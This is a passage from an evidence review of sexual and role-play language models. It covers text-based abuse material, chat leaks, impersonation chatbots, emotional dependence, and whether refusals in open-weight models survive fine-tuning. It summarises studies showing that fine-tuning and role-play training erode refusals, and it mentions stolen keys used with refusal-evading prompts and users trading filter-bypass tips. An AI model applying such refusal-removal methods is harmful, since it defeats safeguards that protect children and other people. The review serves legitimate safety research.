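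### Which harms carry over from images to text

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the case for harm. It describes seven kinds of harm, but it defines its subject as visual material, and some of the harms depend on the material being visual.

An AI-generated picture can show the face of a real victim, and it can waste investigators' time because they have to find out whether the child exists and needs rescuing. A story about an invented child does neither. Text about a real, named child could still humiliate that child if someone shared it, so there the difference between text and pictures is one of degree. Blackmail with a fake nude also depends on other people believing the picture, and they are much less likely to believe a role-play transcript.

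The claims that such material makes abuse seem normal, or leads people into offending, could apply equally to text, because they concern the effect on the user. A long conversation with a character might affect someone more than a picture does. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Does it make abuse seem normal?

The argument is roughly that people who look at abuse images often play down the harm instead of openly approving of abuse, and that generated material gives them a better excuse because no child took part. On this account, repeated use then weakens their inhibitions, they want something more extreme, and some eventually approach a real child. In online groups where everyone shares the excuse, no one challenges it.

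Each step is plausible, but the evidence for the whole chain is thin. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that evidence of a direct link between harm-minimising beliefs and offending risk is "scant". Their best support is a 2022 survey by Insoll and colleagues of people who used abuse images. Those who used them more often, or looked at more extreme ones, were more likely to have sought contact with children, and many feared that their behaviour would escalate. However, these people were looking at images of real children. A strong sexual interest in children could also lead someone both to use more material and to seek contact, even if the material had no effect.

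The qualitative evidence has a similar weakness. *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, an analysis of newspaper reports, describes a man with more than 30,000 cartoon or computer-generated images who said he could see himself going on to worse offences. His admission deserves attention because it counted against him. But newspapers report on people who were caught, so the reports can't show what happens to people who weren't.

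Research on sexual fantasies about children suggests that their link to abuse may differ from person to person. *Are Sex Drive and Hypersexuality Associated with Pedophilic Interest* surveyed men in the general community. Among men with no previous convictions, it found no link between these fantasies and having abused a child. Among men with convictions for both violence and property crime, those who fantasised more were more likely to report abuse. The survey was done at one point in time and relied on men admitting to serious crimes. It also measured fantasies, which people can have without reading or generating anything. Still, the findings fit a common theory in which sexual interest is a motive and other factors, such as antisocial traits or alcohol, determine whether someone acts on it.

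Researchers have paid very little attention to written fiction. In *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on fictional material of every kind, from stories to dolls. They found a lack of data on people attracted to children, and no meaningful association with sexual aggression in related areas of research. They treat the idea that written stories encourage escalation as a concern based on social learning theory, not as an established result. CyberScoop therefore goes too far in writing that research "has shown" that engaging with virtual material can deepen an addiction and lead to escalation. A National Crime Agency official quoted by IWF stated as fact that AI-generated abuse material plays a role in normalising and escalating abuse, which also goes too far, at least when applied to text.

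### Does it help people groom children?

People use "grooming" to describe several worries about these models, including that an offender could practise on a role-play model. IWF warns that chatbots let offenders simulate sexual conversations with children, and that text alone could give them information on how to commit abuse. It also reports that some services combining chat with image generation have given users guidance on grooming.

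The possibility that an offender would practise approaching a child is more serious with a role-play model than with a story model, because the user can try an approach repeatedly and without risk on a character who answers. But a model trained largely on erotic fiction and role-play is likely to make the fictional child far more compliant than a real one. It is not known whether such practice would help an offender or mislead him.

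A model might also give offenders direct advice. This risk has little to do with fiction, and the documented examples include ordinary commercial chatbots. IWF analysts found dark-web forum users describing how they got technical help from such chatbots with setting up image generators, after hiding why they wanted it. Offenders can also get advice without a model. In February 2024 the IWF obtained a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting sexual images from children, whose author claimed to have done it.

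One developer has tested its own open-weight model for assistance with abuse, though not for fiction. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss model, uses a test that other researchers built from Swiss Supreme Court decisions so that the requests resemble clearly illegal conduct. The new version refused more often than its predecessor and about as often as other models of similar size. With its refusals removed, it was no more helpful than altered models that anyone could already download. This suggests that publishing this model added little to the danger, but it does not show that the altered models already available are safe.

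An offender could also show generated text to a child to make sexual contact seem ordinary. A prosecutor in one of the newspaper reports raised this concern about cartoons, and it presumably applies to stories too. Existing erotica could be used the same way, so the added risk from a language model would be that it could tailor the text to a particular child.

### Could it replace offending?

Some philosophers have argued that fictional sexual material about children might keep some people attracted to children from offending by giving them another outlet. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, discusses a 2018 version of this argument by Moen and Sterri, who also argued that material made without a real child may not be harmful in itself. That second claim applies better to text than to images, because text models don't need photographs of children for training.

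The evidence for the second part is also weak. Some researchers have found that sexual offences, including child abuse, fell in places where pornography became easier to get. But many other things changed at the same time, and the studies compared whole populations, so they can't show whether the people who used the material were the ones who offended less.

A study of people who own childlike sex dolls is more relevant. Lievesley and colleagues report that owners expressed less inclination to commit abuse than non-owners who were attracted to children, and were less preoccupied with sex. This could be because the dolls worked as a substitute, because people with better self-control were more likely to buy one, or because owners had a stronger reason to present themselves as harmless. The result may also not apply to language models, which, unlike dolls, can write new scenarios on request.

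*The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* reports another survey, of men who described themselves as attracted to boys, in which 84.5% said that abuse images "rarely" or "never" increased their desire for sexual acts with minors. These men had an obvious interest in giving that answer. The same paper describes a follow-up study by Seto and Eke of people convicted over abuse images, in which 1.3% committed a known contact offence in the next two and a half years. That low figure is evidence against the idea that most users soon go on to abuse a child, but it counts only detected offences, and 24% of the group already had a conviction for a contact offence against a minor. The study also had no comparison group to show how many would have offended without the images.

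Ó Ciardha and colleagues reject the comparison with medically supervised drug substitutes. A clinic controls the dose and sees the patient, while a person with a downloaded model has an unlimited supply and no supervision. This is a good reason not to call such models a treatment, but it doesn't show that unsupervised use increases offending. They also don't rule out that some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated abuse material, could help certain people avoid offending.

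Part of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the claim that this material is harmless needs extraordinary evidence, because children would be harmed if it were wrong. Lievesley and colleagues complain that governments have policed fictional material without data, and that fear of escalation has crowded out research on how people use it. The material could also make some people less likely to offend and others more likely. If each group were ten users in a thousand, a study of the average effect could find nothing, even though the second group had become more dangerous to children.

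A useful study would follow people attracted to children for several years, record what they read, generated or viewed, and compare later offending among people with similar histories. It would have to distinguish the effects of text from those of images, and the effects of reading a story from those of role-playing in one. Recruitment would be difficult because many countries prosecute the conduct participants would have to disclose. Researchers also could not ethically assign anyone to use the material.

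## What other harms, and what benefits, have been documented?

Most of the other harms have been documented on commercial services, partly because a company's database can leak and researchers can search its website, while someone who runs a model at home leaves almost nothing to examine. Evidence about a company's chatbot may not apply to a downloaded model. Hobbyists have clearly caused one of these harms themselves, by training models on stories without asking the people who wrote them.

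### Leaks of private chats

From late August to mid-September 2025, a Hong Kong company left the conversations on its two AI-girlfriend apps open to the internet. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) reports that the leak exposed 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users. The system that delivered the messages had no protection. heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports that anyone with the right link could also see users' internet addresses and how much they had spent.

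That is about 100 messages per user. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a much bigger leak, of about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of a general-purpose assistant, or about 12 per user. Leaks from companion apps affect fewer people but reveal more about each of them.

Neither leak was related to which model wrote the replies, and nor were the faults that the security company Oversecured found in popular Android chatbot apps. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes an app whose code contained the developer's private key for Google's cloud service. SecurityBrief mentions another, with more than 50 million installs, in which a malicious advert could have read stored conversations. Nobody has shown that these weaknesses led to a leak or that a criminal used them.

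Companies can also pass on users' chats legally. Character.AI, which blocks sexual conversations, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that a newly formed company won the auction for the platform on 2 December with a bid of more than $32 million. If the court approves the sale, the buyer will also get adult users' chat histories.

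The first version of the deal covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, along with location data and the company's internal risk scores. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed it, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Character.AI now says the sale excludes under-18 accounts. Some of its chatbots had told users they would keep conversations confidential, but a language model can write such a promise regardless of the company's policy.

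People who run a model at home avoid all of this unless they leave the computer open to the internet, as the owners of the servers UpGuard found did. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for exposed computers on a larger scale in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. Using a search engine for internet-connected machines, they found 320,102 self-hosted services by 20 April 2025, of which 155,423 ran Ollama and 4,234 ran llama.cpp.

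The total is a poor estimate of how many hobbyists are at risk. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, a general programming tool, and 15,219 copies of ComfyUI, which people mostly use to make images. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the services, so more than a quarter were not on home computers. A month earlier, UpGuard had found only about 400 llama.cpp servers at any one time, less than a tenth of the later figure. The search engine may have listed servers that were no longer online.

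Hou and colleagues tested what a stranger could do with a sample of the services, such as running or deleting a model, but they didn't collect private conversations. A stranger who reaches an open server can't always see what its owner has typed. Community models do leak, but the only documented cases of leaked erotic role-play are the three servers UpGuard reported.

### Chatbots that impersonate real people

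Between about September 2023 and July 2024, a man in Massachusetts built at least three chatbots from a woman's name, picture and personal details. He admitted this in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). According to the statement, for example, a chatbot could give the woman's real home address to a stranger who asked where she lived, and invite the stranger over.

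In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, but the chatbots were a small part of the case. According to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025), he harassed more than a dozen women, used over 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, broke into victims' accounts and posted thousands of fake sexual images. He also pleaded guilty to possessing child abuse images. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat the chatbots alone.

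It is also hard to say how much harm the chatbots added. Strangers were still sending many of the victims threatening messages at the time of sentencing, but the defendant had spread the women's details in many other ways. For example, he wrote a false sexual profile of one victim that gave her home address, which required no AI. A chatbot can also answer questions at any hour as if it were the woman, which could make a stranger more likely to turn up, though the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention anyone doing so.

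The case is probably better evidence about websites than about models. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that one of the chatbots was on a site for sexual chatbots. GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots* says both platforms let users design their own characters. The agreed facts don't name a model, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist's fine-tune wrote the replies. The man needed only a public site where strangers would find the chatbot and a character description containing his victim's address. He could have written the same description for a model at home, but nobody else would have talked to it unless he put it online.

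Impersonation is common on filtered services too, though usually of famous people. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, counted 2.2 billion chats with characters based on celebrities, athletes and K-pop singers, about a tenth of all chats with characters they could link to an existing fictional world or fan community. Most of these people will never know what users wrote. The harm is clearer when someone finds the chatbot, as in 2024, when Character.AI removed one based on a murdered woman after her father complained.

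### Stolen accounts

Some people who run sexual role-play services steal access to commercial models. In October 2024 the security company Permiso reported that its researchers had published a working key to one of their own Amazon cloud accounts as an experiment. Within minutes someone was using the key to run a role-play service, with prompts that got round the models' refusals. The account handled more than 75,000 requests in two days, nearly all of them sexual and some involving child abuse.

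The owner of a stolen account has to pay for everything the thief's customers write. A single bait account is enough to show that criminals look for account keys and use them for role-play, but not how often this happens.

The thief didn't use a community model. They could have downloaded one for free but would still have had to pay for computers to run it, while the stolen key gave access to both a model and computers. Someone who runs a small model on their own graphics card has no reason to steal a key, so community models might reduce this kind of theft a little, but nobody seems to have tested that.

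### Authors who never agreed

Hobbyists have trained their models on other people's fiction all along, from the amateur stories used for Erebus to the copyrighted books used for ConicCat's model. The evidence is unusually direct because the makers list their sources themselves.

The biggest known collection came from Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit fan-fiction site. In spring 2025 someone copied about 12.6 million publicly visible works from it and uploaded them to Hugging Face as training text. The organisation that runs AO3 sent a copyright notice, and Hugging Face disabled the page. This stopped new downloads there but could not remove copies people had already downloaded. It is unclear whether anyone trained a story model on this copy.

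Fan-fiction writers lose control over how other people use their work. They usually publish for free, so lost sales are rarely their main complaint. A model trained on an explicit story written for a small group of fans, who knew the characters and read the warnings, can reproduce its style for anyone. Lee and Joseph cite research in which authors feared that AI would replace their intentions with plagiarised or generic ideas. Other authors were open to letting a model adapt their work if readers enjoyed it more.

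Scraping also harms readers. AO3 has advised writers who want some protection from it to restrict their stories to registered users, which hides them from everyone else.

Commercial developers, like hobbyists, have trained models on fiction without permission. But a story model depends on such text more directly than a general assistant does, because its maker chose the stories for their style and subject.

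### What people look for in role-play

Two studies of Character.AI describe in the most detail the scenarios people want. Users write the platform's characters, including each character's greeting. Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million greetings in English between July 2024 and January 2025 and analysed them mostly with software.

At least a quarter of the characters, and perhaps more than half, came from existing fiction or were based on celebrities. Anime and other animated series were the most popular source. Romance was common, often between shy teenagers at school or with a jealous, distant or abusive boyfriend. Other greetings let the user play someone coming out as transgender, or an autistic person whose partner comforts them.

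The greetings also tended to give the user the weaker role. Two students who didn't know the purpose of the study each read 300 greetings chosen at random. They judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. They judged the user more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%.

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, gathered descriptions of 5.76 million chatbots between April and August 2025. They read and coded 2,468 of them, 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random.

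| What the description contained | Most popular | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user, or a hint of one | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The categories overlap, so a character such as a possessive mafia boss who threatens the user could count in five of them. Of the popular descriptions that gave a gender, 87% included at least one male character.

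Violence and obsession were about twice as common among popular characters as among random ones. The most obvious explanation is that users like these themes, but popular characters may also have longer descriptions, which give a coder more text to find them in, and a site can make a character more popular by recommending it.

Neither study measured whether these scenarios affect users. Lee and Joseph suggest that researchers study how powerful, difficult male characters affect women's mental health, but they judge most of the site to be fairly harmless fan fiction. The plots closely resemble existing romance fiction, as they also point out, and enjoying a mafia romance is poor evidence that someone wants a violent partner.

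### What a filtered site can show

Character.AI's filter mostly acts on the chatbot's replies, so it leaves many violent or romantic premises visible in the character descriptions. The descriptions are good evidence of what people wanted to set up, but they don't show what happened in users' conversations with the characters, which neither research team read.

They also can't show how many people want explicit scenes, because makers have little reason to write an explicit description for a site that will block the scene, and people who mainly want sex can go elsewhere. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts and found far more frustration about too little sexual content than about too much. Users described replies that stopped halfway and blocks on even cuddling or kissing, and some swapped advice on getting round the filter.

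The site's users may also differ from people who download models. Lee and Joseph cite web-traffic estimates that more than half of the site's users were 24 or younger, but nobody has comparable figures for people who run a model at home.

The themes probably carry over to role-play models, because people can describe a jealous vampire or a cruel employer in much the same way to either kind of model. The percentages may differ, because an unfiltered model will take the scene further. No study has measured how far people go when the model has no filter.

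A smaller group of Reddit users had the opposite problem, with chatbots turning ordinary stories sexual, sometimes in role-play about parents and children. One user posted a coercive scene with a warning for readers it might distress. The service was trying to block such text. The problem is probably more common with a model fine-tuned on erotica, such as Erebus, but nobody has counted how often it happens or how many people it upsets.

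### Access by minors

About a tenth of the American accounts in the first proposed Character.AI sale, 2.1 million, were registered to minors. The true number of young users is probably higher, since children can give a false age, though some accounts will have been inactive. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate from spring 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The estimate covers every kind of companion, and many of the teenagers' conversations will have had nothing to do with sex.

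Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations in November 2025, but many smaller sites do much less to check age. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that many romantic chatbot platforms asked for no verifiable proof of age, and users often only had to tick a box. Small teams or single developers run some of these platforms. One man's site, launched in March, had nearly 400 users and earned about $100 a month, so he could hardly afford an expensive age check.

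Free downloads often have no age check, so some teenagers have almost certainly run an explicit model at home, but no study has counted them. Running one requires a suitable computer and some technical skill, which must put many others off, especially when a website works on any phone.

The effect on teenagers is just as uncertain. An explicit story from a model may affect them much as the same story on a website would, or a character that replies to them may have a stronger effect. No study has compared the two.

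### Emotional dependence

The most serious claims concern a boy aged 14 and a girl aged 13 who died by suicide after long involvement with Character.AI. Their families' lawsuits allege that its chatbots contributed to the deaths. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the boy's case and related lawsuits, so no trial decided what part the chatbots had played. The cases are a strong reason to study the risk, but they can't show how common it is.

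Less extreme problems are easier to find. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 830 posts about feeling addicted to Character.AI. People wrote that they had skipped classes, lost sleep or dropped hobbies, and several posted screenshots showing more than 19 hours of use in a day. One person spent nearly seven hours a day on the site to feel less lonely and concluded that it had made the loneliness worse. Another was grateful that the site had helped them move away from more harmful addictions.

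These posts show that some people feel unable to stop. They can't show what share of users feel this way, because the researchers looked for posts about addiction. "Addiction" is also the users' own word, not a diagnosis.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom also shared their chats. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used them heavily and had little support from other people. Lee and Joseph summarise an earlier survey of companion-chatbot users by Liu and colleagues, which found that longer sessions were associated with more loneliness among people who wanted real friendships, but less loneliness among those who were less interested in them.

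Lee and Joseph write that longer sessions worsen loneliness in the first group, but a survey can't establish that the sessions are the cause, because lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer.

A 2025 experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI only partly solved this problem. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, in personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding, the most relevant one here, is still a correlation. Everyone used the chatbot, so the experiment couldn't show how people would have felt without one.

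There is even less evidence about effects on relationships. One Reddit user worried about never finding a partner as good as the chatbot. Some users of Replika, a companion app, have said that it improved their relationships with other people. The effects could easily differ from user to user.

All of these studies used commercial services. A community role-play model may be more harmful because it will write sexual scenes on request, the user can shape the character exactly, and no company can step in when someone talks to it for 19 hours. But setting it up takes effort, and a small model often forgets details and breaks the illusion.

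### What studies of benefits have measured

Relief of loneliness is the benefit with the best evidence. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot. Their loneliness fell about as much as it did for people who talked to another person, and more than it did for people who watched videos. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments are better evidence of cause than the surveys. But the sessions were short and the longest experiment lasted only a week, so the results don't rule out that a chatbot could relieve loneliness each evening but increase it over a year.

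Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who found the app useless or harmful were less likely to still be using it.

The evidence on sexual exploration is much weaker. Kieserman and colleagues quote users who tried out sexual interests with a chatbot, or who valued the experience of being loved. One user role-played situations that had set off mental health crises, and called this an important part of recovery. These accounts are believable, and makers of community characters give similar ones. But to show a benefit, a study would have to ask people about their sexual confidence, shame or relationships before and after they used a model, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't use one.

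Writers on Reddit gave similar accounts of their own work. Some said Character.AI helped them get past writer's block, and others enjoyed being surprised by ideas that weren't theirs. One said it helped them turn unfinished fan-fiction ideas into good storylines. Nobody measured whether their own writing improved, and a person could also practise less because the model writes half of every scene. Story models may suit novelists better than a chat site because the writer can edit every paragraph, but this is a guess based on how the programs work.

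Besides privacy, downloaded models have the advantage that no company can change the character. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users protested, and researchers published at least two studies of their discussions. A model file on a home computer will work the same way for as long as its owner keeps it. This is good for someone who values the character, but it may be bad for someone trying to give it up.

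### How strong the evidence is for each harm

In this table, "shown" means that at least one documented case or study supports the claim, not that the harm is common. "Conjectured" means the harm is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it.

| Harm | Rating | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use of authors' work without consent | Shown for community models | Makers' own lists of training text |
| Private chats exposed by a badly configured server | Shown for community models | Three servers found by UpGuard |
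| Private chats leaked from a company's systems | Shown only for commercial services | 43 million messages from two companion apps |
| Chatbots that impersonate a private person | Shown only for commercial services; model unknown | The Massachusetts stalking case |
| Theft of accounts for sexual role-play | Shown only for commercial services | Permiso's bait account |
| Distress at unwanted sexual scenes | Shown only for commercial services | Reddit posts read by Kieserman and colleagues; the maker of Erebus warns of explicit bias |
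| Use by minors | Shown only for commercial services | 2.1 million Character.AI accounts registered to minors |
| Compulsive use | Shown only for commercial services | Users' own accounts; how common it is remains unknown |
| Lasting loneliness caused by chatbots | Conjectured | Surveys and one experiment found correlations |
| Suicide | Conjectured | Lawsuits against Character.AI, without a court finding on cause |
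| Damage to relationships, including from violent role-play | Conjectured | A few users' worries; no study of cause |

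## Can a developer stop its released model being retrained on adult fiction?

Probably not. A developer can make retraining slower and more expensive, and can forbid it in a licence, but no known method reliably prevents it once the weights are public. The argument has five premises:

1. Refusals are behaviour that a model learns in training, and they exist only in its weights.
2. Anyone who downloads the weights can train them further.
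3. Training on explicit fiction makes explicit writing more probable and refusals less probable.
4. No safeguard that a developer builds into the weights survives enough further training.
5. After release, the developer can't recall the copies or control how people use them.

Nobody seriously disputes that a model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in its weights, or that the owner of a copy can change those weights. The evidence on the other premises is more mixed.

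### How much fine-tuning weakens refusals

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, relays the view that refusal training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. If so, someone who fine-tunes a chatbot on erotica mainly has to stop it from refusing, rather than teach it how to write sex scenes.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's refusal training by accident. The researchers fine-tuned two chatbots with strong refusal training, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, based on uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst grade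 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5. When the researchers instead used 100 harmful examples, the share reached 80% for Llama 2 and 92% for GPT-3.5.

Both models are now old, but later results on newer ones are mostly similar. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless instructions and found that they complied with substantially more unsafe requests in every case. The results also varied with the random numbers used in training. In the most extreme case, changing only those numbers moved one model's compliance rate from 73% to 82%.

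When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, most of the increase disappeared. This suggests that unfamiliar text causes most of the increase, and explicit fiction is very unlike anything an assistant normally writes. The study is weaker, though, because the paper calls both models instruction-tuned but links to their base versions. If the team used the base versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

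The same Canadian group later found a less consistent pattern. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on harmless tasks and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. The models generally became less safe early in training but recovered later, and both models with 8 billion weights ended up about as safe as they began. Some apparent failures were grading errors. Models trained on multiple-choice tests answered harmful questions with a single letter, which the grading software often marked as unsafe. Results also depended on the test questions used. After training on school mathematics, one model looked safer than before on one set and less safe on another.

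Training on role-play has a clearer effect. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each to play a different character. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.5% to 74.8% on average, and the copies trained as villains refused least often. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused only 23.5% of the requests, while the one trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%.

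The researchers then trained three models to play ten of the characters. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, which keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the riskiest training examples. The table shows the average share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Before | After ordinary role-play training | After protective role-play training |
|---|---|---|---|
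| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 95% | 73% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 94% | 81% | 92% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion weights | 98% | 91% | 95% |

None of this training text was erotic. Cruel and possessive characters are popular in romantic role-play, so a hobbyist's training text may contain more villains than the researchers' did. But hobbyists usually train one model on many characters, which could dilute each character's effect.

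So retraining often weakens a model's refusals by accident, but not always, and the size of the effect varies a lot. Deliberately removing them is far more reliable. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. A maker of adult fiction models can also test the result and keep training until the refusals stop.

### Does adult fiction weaken unrelated safeguards?

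Training a model to write sex scenes might also make it more willing to help with fraud or weapons. There seems to be no published test of whether explicit fiction about adults, by itself, has this effect.

One hobbyist researcher planned such a test but found that many of the most promising models didn't refuse sexual requests reliably enough for it to work, according to the blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. The researcher instead fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on about 2,000 factual answers rewritten with profanity. The model became ruder and less coherent. The researcher reviewed the 75 answers that the grading software had rated worst and judged only a minority clearly malicious, compared with none from the original model.

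The post is part of research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, another post, describes fine-tuning a version of GPT on harmless but scatological answers. The model then occasionally gave dangerous replies, such as encouraging someone to mix household cleaning products.

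The nearest test with fiction is a student project, *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, which reports that a small model fine-tuned on a fiction dataset showed only traces of misalignment. The usual grading method had given a higher figure because it counted as misaligned many replies that were merely written like fiction. For example, a user who planned to try scuba diving without training got a long comic monologue. The students reasonably excluded such replies because they were looking for a general change in the model's behaviour, but a flippant answer is still dangerous to a diver who takes it seriously.

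These small experiments mostly measure how a model answers ordinary questions, not whether it refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives another reason to expect a limited effect. Training on human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Erebus and similar models learned from human-written stories, although many newer role-play models learned partly from machine-written text.

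*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on ordinary harmless data weakens a model's refusals only modestly, but that training it to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones. Retraining on adult fiction could therefore have the larger effect if the model used to refuse to write lawful sex scenes.

A proper test would start with an assistant that refuses both explicit fiction and dangerous requests. Researchers would train one copy on explicit stories about adults and another on the same amount of clean fiction, then compare how often each refused requests about weapons or fraud. The second copy is needed because training on any fiction might weaken refusals. The test hardly applies to a story model built directly on a base model, because the base model had no refusal training to lose.

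### Leaving text out of the original training data

A developer could try to prevent a model from learning an ability by removing the relevant text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. Software searched every training document for terms from a long technical list. The strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two of the terms, which removed about 8% of the collection. A milder version used a small language model to keep some of the flagged documents in the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

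O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with other defences, and filtering did not visibly affect their unrelated abilities. The team reports that people could consistently undo earlier defences within several hundred steps.

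This is the best evidence that a built-in safeguard can survive retraining, but the filtering had limits even for biology. The filtered models could still use the answer to a question when it appeared in an accompanying passage. None of the team's defences withstood an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning. The tests also measured only whether the models knew certain facts, not whether they could help someone build a weapon.

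*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens out of training data instead of whole documents, partly because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful text. It also describes removing an existing capability from a base model as extremely hard, so developers have to filter before training.

Filtering training data seems to be better at keeping knowledge out of a model than at preventing later changes to its behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models trained on differently chosen text, including one trained on a filtered collection. All four became misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on narrow sets of bad advice. Writing erotica takes some knowledge, since a model has to have learned the vocabulary somewhere, but it depends mostly on style and willingness.

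### Training a model to resist change

Some researchers try to make a finished model hard to retrain. In circuit breaking, one of the best-known methods, the developer trains the model so that its internal calculations go wrong when it processes text on a forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that this worked about as well as filtering until somebody fine-tuned the model. After that it quickly stopped working, even when the new training text was only Wikipedia articles. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also kept a model from using dangerous information in the prompt.

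For fiction, such a defence would also have to distinguish between two very similar kinds of training. A publisher might fine-tune a model on romance novels without explicit sex scenes, while a hobbyist uses romance novels that include them. The two collections share most of their vocabulary, plots and sentence patterns, so a defence that blocked the hobbyist would probably damage the publisher's model too.

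Other methods work only if the person doing the fine-tuning cooperates. Zhao and colleagues' protective training is one, and *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts several more from research on how models forget. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested another, SafeLoRA, which adjusts the changes made in fine-tuning to preserve the model's safety training. At its safest settings, it made their two Llama models safer but reduced their accuracy on the task they were learning, by about 19 percentage points in the worst case.

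A hobbyist who wants no refusals will skip these steps. But someone who wants a model to write sexual text about adults and still refuse to write it about children could use them, and might accept somewhat worse prose as a result. The developer can't require this, but it could publish the tools and make them easy to use.

### Why erotic fiction is harder to keep out than biology

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* targeted a subject with a specialised vocabulary. A document that mentions two rare laboratory terms is probably about biology, and a general-purpose model loses little without it. But the words in a sex scene also appear in medical advice, news reports, court judgments and ordinary novels. A word list would discard many of those, just as a filter in AI Dungeon flagged players' innocent stories. A looser filter would leave a lot of sexual text in the training data. Token-level filtering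 might save the rest of a novel that has one explicit chapter, but software would still have to decide where the explicit part begins.

Even if a developer removed all adult fiction from the training data, the model would still learn about bodies, affection, jealousy and dialogue from other text. An explicit scene combines these with a fairly small extra vocabulary. It also doesn't need to be as accurate as a laboratory procedure, which a single wrong step can ruin, because readers forgive many errors in a love scene and a writer can correct mistakes.

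Replacement text is also plentiful. The third generation of Erebus was trained on 2.3 billion tokens of stories, about 7.5 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre cards. At the same speed, training on a story collection the size of Erebus's would take about 128 hours on two cards and cost about $770, assuming each card rents for $3 an hour. Several hobbyists have had sponsors for training on a similar scale.

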